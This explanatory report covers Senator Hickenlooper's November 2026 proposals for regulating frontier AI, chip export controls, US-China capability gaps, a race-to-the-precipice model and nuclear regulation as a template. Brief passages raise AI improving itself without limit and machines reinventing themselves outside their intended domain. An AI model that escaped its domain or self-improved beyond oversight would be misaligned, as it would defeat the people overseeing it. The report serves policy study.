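# Senator Hickenlooper's November 2026 Proposals for Regulating Frontier AI

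## The interview and the senator who gave it

John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, gave a short interview at a business conference on 16 November 2026. He argued that the United States should stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI) and also put safeguards on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He pointed out that the government already regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes, and he doubted that AI needs unlimited freedom to improve itself. He also said that data centers, which house the computers that run AI, should pay for the power lines and substations they make necessary.

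Hickenlooper left most of the details open in the interview. Some appear in bills he has sponsored, and others in a letter dated 19 November to his colleagues Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for Senate majority leader (Sen. John Hickenlooper's office, 2026). What he proposes, and how firmly, differs between the interview, the bills and the letter.

### The conference in Detroit

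The Fortune 500 Innovation Forum took place in Detroit on 16 and 17 November. Brady (2026) announced it in March, in *Fortune to host Fortune 500 Innovation Forum in Detroit in November*, as a place to debate how the country can foster innovation. China was on the agenda from the start. Fortune (2026) wrote in its description of the event that American companies face growing competition from China and other emerging economies, and often fall behind on cost, scale and speed. The audience was mostly executives, founders and policymakers, which may have affected how much Hickenlooper emphasized winning.

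Diane Brady, the magazine's executive editorial director, interviewed Hickenlooper by video link, as he did not travel to Detroit. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported the conversation the same afternoon. The news story quotes some of his remarks, paraphrases others and includes only one of Brady's questions, so several of his positions appear only in Gioino's wording.

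AI was already a prominent political subject by then. In September, *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* (Gioino, 2026) had described officials on both sides breaking their silence about AI safety. Democrats then won control of the Senate in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Gioino lists data centers and the AI buildout among the issues most often cited to explain the vote.

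### Hickenlooper's office and re-election

Hickenlooper, who is 74, came to politics from business. The National Governors Association's biography, *Gov. John Hickenlooper*, records that he began as a geologist and later opened restaurants and brewpubs, including one that helped revive a run-down part of central Denver. He was mayor of Denver from 2003 to 2011 and governor of Colorado from 2011 to 2019, and he entered Congress in 2021. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quotes him as saying that in those earlier jobs he had watched local officials go through "contortions" to build infrastructure under badly written laws.

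Senator John Hickenlooper sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense's Use of AI Software* (2026), published by his office in February, lists him as Ranking Member, the most senior member from the minority party, of the committee's Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy. The subcommittee oversees the responsible use of new technologies, including AI, and investigates harm to consumers.

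He has also run such a subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024) shows him chairing a hearing in November 2024, when Democrats last held the majority. Chairs come from the majority party, so after the midterm result he could return to that role in January 2027 if he keeps the assignment. A chair can call hearings and decide which subjects get time, but cannot impose a rule on an AI company. Of the two technologies he named, his committee handles civil aviation, while nuclear weapons belong mainly to the Armed Services Committee.

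Hickenlooper won his second six-year term on 3 November against Mark Baisley, a Republican state senator. He led 61% to 35% on election night. Frank (2026) reports in *Incumbent John Hickenlooper triumphs in U.S. Senate race* that the Associated Press called the race within minutes of the polls closing, after a campaign that had drawn little attention. Hickenlooper had focused his campaign on President Trump, whom he blamed for high gas prices and for cronyism in the White House. Frank does not mention AI, so the result is weak evidence of what Colorado voters think of Hickenlooper's views on it. Hickenlooper has said that this term will be his last, so he can pursue the subject until January 2033 without facing those voters again.

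### What he said, in order

Gioino's article reports these positions, in this sequence:

1. AI may not need unlimited "recursive learning", apparently his phrase for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round.
2. Machines that reinvent themselves, sometimes outside the domain they are supposed to stay in, should cause real concern.
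3. The AI companies are pushing as fast as they can, and that is good.
4. American frontier AI should be the best in the world, because it has the potential to dominate the globe.
5. The country already regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes, and it should look at which basic safeguards AI needs.
6. He is not comfortable with sharing American technology with China at any level.
7. Data centers should first guarantee that they will not bring loud noise, hazards or nuisances to the places where they are built.
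8. Under a bipartisan energy bill that he supports, data centers would bear the whole cost of new power lines and substations.
9. That bill is a compromise, which would put wind and solar power on an equal footing with natural gas, and he wishes it went further.
10. The midterm result gives Democrats a to-do list, "almost an audition", and no mandate.

Hickenlooper's positions on data centers are much firmer than his positions on frontier models. The week before, the Senate had voted 73 to 25 to begin debating the bill behind the data center positions, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. He said "maybe" about self-improvement and said "we need to look at" what the safeguards should be, which commits him to studying the question but not to any particular answer.

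The third position is also in tension with the first. Hickenlooper approves of companies moving as fast as they can, and they do so partly by having their own models help with the research. He did not say at what point acceptable speed becomes unlimited self-improvement.

### What a frontier model is

Like most people in the debate, Hickenlooper used the word "frontier" without defining it. An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. Training has two main stages.

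The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a piece of text and has to predict the next word. Suppose the text is "The capital of Colorado is" and the model gives "Denver" a probability of 20%. The training program then changes each weight very slightly to make "Denver" more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words, on many thousands of specialized chips, for weeks or months. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, which the model learns in the process.

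In the second stage, the developer turns this predictor into something people can use. The model learns from examples of good answers. It also learns through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task such as fixing a faulty program, an automatic check or a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Either stage can include training on images, sound and the use of other software.

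Developers can usually forecast that a larger training run will produce a better model. They are much worse at forecasting which particular abilities it will have, and they discover many of these only by testing the finished model. This is a problem for regulators from the outset, because they can learn little about what a model can do from its design documents.

A company can release a model by putting it in an app, selling access so that other firms' software can send it requests, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. With an app or paid access, the company can still withdraw the model or change its safeguards, but it can't do either to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

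A company can use a model internally for weeks or months before any of this happens. Staff have to use it to find its faults. If it writes good code and can run experiments, it speeds up the company's research from the first day, while competitors do not yet have it. Public release also requires preparation that internal use does not, such as filters against misuse and enough chips for millions of users. Gioino connects Hickenlooper's remarks to this practice and cites a September paper in which more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in what AI can do. Alan Chan, one of the paper's lead coauthors, said that valid safety mechanisms are not in place.

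In 2026 the federal government could review new models before release, but only if companies agreed. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office in August, described Executive Order 14409 as a voluntary framework for such review. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had handled new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably, and they asked what standards it used to judge a model's risk to national security.

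A law would also have to define which models it covers. The models that are "the most capable at a given time" change, and one that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now. Legislators could set the criteria by the amount of computation used in training, by measured abilities, or by the size of the developer. Each choice would cover a somewhat different set of models, and Hickenlooper did not indicate a preference.

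### The headline and the quotations

According to Fortune's headline, Hickenlooper wants to "regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes". The page's shorter browser title omits nuclear weapons. Hickenlooper himself said, "We regulate nuclear weapons. We have regulations before an airplane can go into service." He added that the country needs to look at "fundamental safeguards and guardrails" for AI.

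The word "like" is Fortune's, and it could suggest something Hickenlooper is not quoted as saying, that AI rules should be as strict as the rules for nuclear weapons or should work in the same way. He named no agency to do the regulating and no bill on frontier models. The quotation plainly supports a more modest argument from precedent, that the United States already regulates powerful technologies, so regulating AI would not be strange. In the article, the remark comes straight after his praise for the companies' speed, and Gioino introduces it as an example of how the country could move fast and still be safe. The article does not give the question that prompted the remark.

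The two examples are regulated too differently to serve as a single model. Private companies build and sell airplanes once a regulator has approved the design, but no company may sell a nuclear weapon to the public. The airplane remark is more informative about method because the word "before" suggests pre-market approval, a rule that a product may not be used or sold until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. Even in that remark, Hickenlooper did not say that AI should be regulated this way. Under such a rule, someone would have to decide whether a model goes "into service" when the public gets it or when the developer's own staff start to rely on it.

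Still, the headline has some basis. Hickenlooper chose the examples, and he could have chosen milder ones. His office's *Science & Innovation* compares AI oversight to the financial audits that companies undergo. An auditor checks a company against a standard and reports the result, and the company normally keeps selling its products in the meantime. Moving from auditors to nuclear weapons and aircraft suggests that he now sees the danger as greater, though two sentences in a live interview are weak evidence of a change of policy. The letter he signed three days later asks for "clear rules of the road" and third-party evaluation, meaning testing by people who do not work for the developer, but does not mention nuclear weapons or airplanes.

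Calling the Detroit remarks a "framework" would also go beyond the quotations, which don't contain the word. Hickenlooper does use it when he means a plan. His office quotes him calling for "a new framework to regulate AI", called "Trust but verify", with three areas of policy: transparency and public understanding of AI, protection of consumers' data, and work with other countries. He also proposed standards for outside auditors of AI companies.

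For comparison, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a written plan that does use nuclear regulation as a model. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check them. The plan is specific enough for a reader to dispute, and Hickenlooper says nothing as specific about frontier models in the interview.

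The other half of the headline, "Democrats' AI line", is an overstatement, because one senator can't set the party's position. In the letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper was still telling Schumer and Van Hollen that the next majority leader should have a plan for AI regulation from the first day, and that he looked forward to hearing their plans.

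## Competing with China while adding rules

In the interview, Hickenlooper linked his approval of the AI companies' speed ("and that's good") to the rivalry with China, which he wants the United States to win. Gioino reports that Brady then asked him about Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. Hickenlooper called his own questions about the company's troubles "not that pressing" and raised the broader question of how secure the country feels in sharing its technology with China "at any level". He said he was not comfortable with it.

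Hickenlooper was expressing unease and did not propose a ban. Taken literally, "at any level" covers chips, chipmaking machines, publicly downloadable model weights, and perhaps joint research. Current policy allows some of this, and the bills before Congress in early December would leave part of it legal. Gioino does not quote Hickenlooper on any particular chip bill. Hickenlooper does not sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, but he can vote on the chip measures when they reach the Senate floor as part of the annual defense bill.

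### How export controls on chips work

Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. They affect AI mainly through chips, because only a few companies can make the specialized processors that training requires. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the current system to 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China. Exporters apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

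A chip's performance largely determines whether it needs an export license. Under the 2023 version of the rules, the exporter multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rules control chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000.

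The effect then depends on how freely the bureau grants licenses. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States. A month later the bureau began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer, stayed off limits.

Few legal sales followed. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the government granted H200 licenses in May, and that sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. Beijing was also restricting the trade. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* describes a January 2026 Chinese directive to block H200 imports and says officials told domestic companies not to buy the chips unless they had to.

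Chips also reach China illegally. A company in a third country buys servers, apparently for its own use, then ships them to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

Chinese developers can also get around the controls by renting chips in a foreign data center and training their models over the internet. Controls on shipments do not prevent this, because no chip enters China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, lists smuggling and remote access among the ways Chinese developers try to make up for their shortage of computing power. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

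### The defense bill and the Nvidia hearing

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, which makes it a useful vehicle for measures that might stall alone. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three chip measures to it:

- The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
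- The Chip Security Act, from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require location tracking on advanced chips. Exporters would have to notify the government if someone diverted or tampered with their product.
- The MATCH Act, from Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, with Schumer and others, covers the equipment used to make chips. The government would press allied countries to adopt matching controls. If they refused, American controls would apply to their companies' equipment.

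A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which only that chip can sign. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. This can show that a chip registered in Texas is not in Shanghai, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting that chip from abroad.

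The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, organized a September letter arguing that Cotton's bill would strengthen the perception that nobody can trust American technology. The Dutch government opposes Ricketts's bill on behalf of ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Roll Call reports that Anthropic, unlike most of the industry, has not joined the lobbying against the bills.

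On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release the combined defense bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it.

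Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Scott described reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told him, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licenses, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

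In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) shares Hickenlooper's goal of American leadership but not his discomfort with sharing technology. He argues that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. On this view, refusing to sell gives foreign chipmakers customers and experience. Supporters of export controls argue that computing power is the resource China lacks most, and that selling it helps China's AI developers immediately.

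Even the AI Overwatch Act is milder than Hickenlooper's remark, since it would keep the H200 available under license. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, came closest to his combination of views. She called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home and for keeping American AI technology from the Chinese military.

### How far Chinese models trail

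American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to about nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates use different measures.

The best-documented figure comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

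p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, which put the models on a single scale. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it half the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

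The gap varied greatly between tests. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 tied at 96% on one mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Private tests are harder to prepare for because developers cannot train on the questions. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. Yet DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its own paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

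Other estimates compare scores instead of dates and make the gap look tiny. Eye on China cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% for March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% for October. Such small percentages are compatible with a lag of many months. If both countries' best models score above 90% on a test, their scores cannot differ by more than 10 points, however much their abilities differ.

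In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have disappeared. Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and it cost 40% less. A week later, the British and American governments' testers published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi was worse at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The results cover only hacking, and the testers called them preliminary.

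Two other groups compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models on cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the highest recent figure, up to nine months. A lead of roughly four to nine months fits most of the harder tests.

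It is less clear how much of that lead comes from export controls. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April that Chinese labs are short of computing power because of the controls and because they have less capital. Eye on China argues that the controls have not produced a significant gap between the best US and Chinese models.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined how a narrow lead affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a short paper in game theory. Their model works as follows:

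1. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters.
2. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.
5. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

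Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because its AI will be safe with that probability. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so the second team stays behind if s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses exactly Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

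The probability of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, which gives these values:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

A closer race is more dangerous because the leader has less room for caution before a rival can pass it. Greater enmity adds to the danger because the second team will take larger risks to avoid losing. The paper also finds, more surprisingly, that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that does not know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety to keep up with them.

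The model supports Hickenlooper's wish for a lead, but a lead over China is not enough, because an American company's closest rivals are other American companies. Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in October. In the model, two tied leaders with an enmity of 1 take no safety precautions, however far behind the Chinese teams are.

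A law that binds every American company can reduce the risk of disaster, but the lead over China limits how strict a US-only law can be before the Americans lose the race. Suppose that two American teams are tied, a Chinese team is 0.4 behind them, and enmity is 1 throughout. Without a law, disaster is certain. If a law requires a safety level of 0.4, the Chinese team still cannot overtake the Americans, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the law requires 0.5, the Chinese team can win with a safety level just under 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to about 90%.

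Unlike the race in the model, AI development may have no single finish line, and a country that comes second may still have powerful AI. In the model, every gain in safety slows development by the same amount, but in practice some precautions barely slow it and some protect the lead.

### Would American limits help China?

The argument against US-only limits is that China would not have to follow them. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the US lead, which is only eight months, will shrink, and China might build the most powerful systems with fewer precautions.

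How much of its lead over China the United States would lose depends on what kind of limit Congress chooses. Suppose a rule delays every new American model by two months for testing. The lead in released models falls from eight months to six but then stays there, because each later model is delayed by the same two months. A rule that slows research itself would keep shrinking the lead. If American progress becomes 10% slower and Chinese progress does not, the United States loses about 1.2 months of its lead each year, and an eight-month lead is gone in less than seven years. Requiring tests before a company's own staff can use a model may also slow research, since the company would have to wait for a tool that speeds up its work.

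Hickenlooper's doubt about unlimited AI self-improvement could conflict with his wish to keep the US ahead of China. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may be growing because US companies use AI to develop their next models faster. Depending on its design, a limit on that practice could restrict one of the main sources of that lead.

PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) presents the Virginia Democrat's view that stronger safety need not mean losing the race to China. Security rules are the clearest case in his favor because they may extend the US lead. A company that protects its model weights from theft keeps them from both criminals and Chinese competitors. The same applies to measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers to gain some of that model's abilities cheaply.

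Another argument is that American companies should use some of their lead over China for safety work. A company six months ahead can spend two months looking for dangerous faults and still finish first, which a company one week ahead cannot do. On this argument, export controls give American companies more time, and regulation makes sure they use it for safety. Without regulation, each company has reason to use the extra time to get ahead of its American rivals.

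American rules do not bind Chinese developers, however, so Chinese models remain a danger no matter how large the American lead is. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to develop cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If Chinese companies publish the weights of models that trail American ones by half a year, any dangerous ability that American companies block with filters may be available to everyone a few months later.

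Some senators want an agreement with China for this reason. On 23 September, the day before a planned summit, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate one with Xi Jinping, China's leader. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for common standards for developing, testing and monitoring frontier models and for human control of autonomous systems. They also wanted technical means of verifying compliance, as arms control treaties often require. If both countries had to meet the same standard, neither would gain an advantage by ignoring it.

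Gioino does not quote Hickenlooper on such an agreement. The agreement would be compatible with tight chip controls, since two countries can accept the same safety standard without trading chips or model weights. Verifying it would be harder to reconcile with Hickenlooper's discomfort about sharing technology "at any level", because inspectors would probably need to learn something about how each country's data centers and models work.

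## How nuclear weapons are regulated and what would carry over to AI

Hickenlooper pointed out that the United States regulates nuclear weapons, but he did not say which of its nuclear rules he would copy. Federal law bars private companies from having nuclear weapons, but they can apply for a license to run a nuclear power plant. International inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them from civilian nuclear material.

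### The government's monopoly on weapons

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes it a crime to knowingly help develop, make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon. The ban, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, applies inside and outside the United States. Offenders face at least 25 years in prison and possibly life.

The exception is the government's own program. The U.S. Code allows officials to produce weapons only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The President can then order the weapons delivered to the Defense Department. Congress originally gave the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, which it later abolished. The Department of Energy now does it. Contractors run most of the department's weapons laboratories and factories, but they do not own the weapons and cannot sell them.

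The Act also restricts information. It defines a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to generate energy. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) describes this definition as broad.

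Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection, but Restricted Data is secret from the start. Under the U.S. Code, it stays secret until officials conclude that they can publish it without undue risk. On the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a physicist who works out a bomb design without seeing a government document holds Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to share such data with intent to harm the country, even for someone who obtained it lawfully.

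If Congress applied these rules to frontier AI, the federal government would own every frontier model. The President would have to approve their production each year, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could build them only as contractors. New training methods would be classified as soon as someone thought of them. Hickenlooper proposed nothing like this, and his approval of the companies' speed makes sense only if they keep building models of their own.

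### Licenses for the civil industry

The rules for nuclear power are closer to what Hickenlooper described, because they let private companies handle a dangerous technology under supervision. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014) puts national defense first but also aims to strengthen "free competition in private enterprise". In 1964 Congress also allowed companies to own special nuclear material, which until then had belonged to the government.

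A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make, own or use a reactor, or a plant that produces nuclear material. The U.S. Code allows the NRC to license commercial applicants. Willfully making, owning or using one of these facilities without a license normally carries up to ten years in prison, far less than the minimum for a weapons offense. The Act provides for construction permits as well as operating licenses, and the people who run the controls need licenses too. The NRC can later change or revoke a license.

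A similar law for AI might require one permit before a company starts a very large training run and another before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses the finished model. The regulator could inspect the company between the two stages. But revoking the second permit would be useless if the company had already published the model's weights.

The NRC also adjusts its rules to the amount of material involved. Its top security category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. Legislators could grade AI rules similarly, so that a university training a small model would face far fewer requirements than a frontier developer.

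In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that those on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues would borrow the principle of "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation. A developer would have to show that certain risks are below limits set in advance, so the regulator would not have to prove that a model is dangerous.

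Proving safety is harder for AI than for reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and backup power supplies. Nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. A regulator could still demand proof of safety, but it would have to accept weaker proof or refuse most applications.

Nuclear law also helps the industry it regulates. To encourage nuclear power, Congress allowed the government to pay part of the damages from an accident and to limit what companies owe. Trout, another researcher in Hatz's review, studied this arrangement as a precedent for AI catastrophes. A similar arrangement for AI would suit a senator who wants both safeguards and American companies that move fast. But a limit on liability leaves taxpayers or victims to cover the remaining damages and gives companies less reason to be careful.

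Some AI companies have themselves asked for licensing. In June 2023, Kahn reported in *The atom bomb or the airliner?* that Microsoft supported licenses for developers of "highly capable" models and for the large data centers that train them. Critics called this regulatory capture, since big companies could afford to comply and small ones might not be able to. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that millions of people manage to get a driver's license. But a license modeled on nuclear regulation would cost much more than a driving test.

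### How inspectors count nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under this or a similar treaty, all but ten countries have given up the right to acquire them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Five of the ten, including the United States and China, belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as recognized nuclear powers. The countries that gave up the right may still have nuclear energy but must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

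Baker describes how the inspections work:

1. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material and check that the buildings match their plans. They also keep the sites under surveillance between visits.
3. They compare their measurements with the country's accounts.
4. They look for secret sites, partly with tips from national intelligence agencies.

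The third step is simple bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 90 and has 307 left, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some of that may be stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error.

To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes its definition, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. A table published by the NRC gives these values:

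| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, so it takes about 10 tonnes of natural uranium to reach the 75 kilograms in the last row.

Bookkeeping works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can be as large as 8 kilograms, which is a significant quantity. Inspectors then depend more on surveillance to notice if someone removes material.

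The system has a good record, but only since governments strengthened it. Baker found that the early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. In the 1990s the IAEA offered countries a stricter agreement that makes it much easier to investigate suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure where that agreement applies.

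Protection against theft is largely outside this system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that each country guards its own material and that the IAEA has no legal authority over how it does so. An AI agency with the same powers would have no authority over security, which is an important gap because someone could steal a model by copying its weights.

### Chips, training runs and model weights

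The usual comparison matches nuclear material with advanced chips, enrichment with training, and a warhead with the weights of a dangerous model.

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that both have civil and military uses, cost a lot to produce and come from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can also count them. Baker considers the supply of high-end chips even more concentrated than that of uranium, which makes it easier to record who buys them.

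Counting has another advantage, because inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose that a company secretly uses 1% of the chips in a data center for a forbidden training run, and that an inspector can tell whether a particular chip took part. If the inspector checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of the guilty ones is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 chips, that is about 95%, even if the data center contains 100,000.

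Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material because they are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not pick them up. Enrichment plants also release tiny particles that inspectors can detect some distance away. A large data center's electricity use and heat can reveal where it is, but not what it is computing.

It would also be difficult to define a significant quantity of chips. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so that amount changes little, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model depends on the developer's methods and how long the developer is willing to wait. For example, 5,000 chips running for 200 days can do about the same work as 10,000 running for 100. Methods also improve, and if the computation needed halved each year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 1,250 after three years to catch the same model.

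Training a model resembles enriching uranium in that both turn a fairly harmless input into something more powerful, in large facilities and over a long time. But inspectors can measure enrichment. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%, so a sample shows how close a country is to a bomb. No measurement of a half-trained model is as informative. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this objection and adds that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

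Testing the model helps, but testers can miss abilities they don't know how to bring out. A developer can also use far fewer chips to add abilities after the main training run, for example by distillation. An inspector who watched only the largest runs would miss this.

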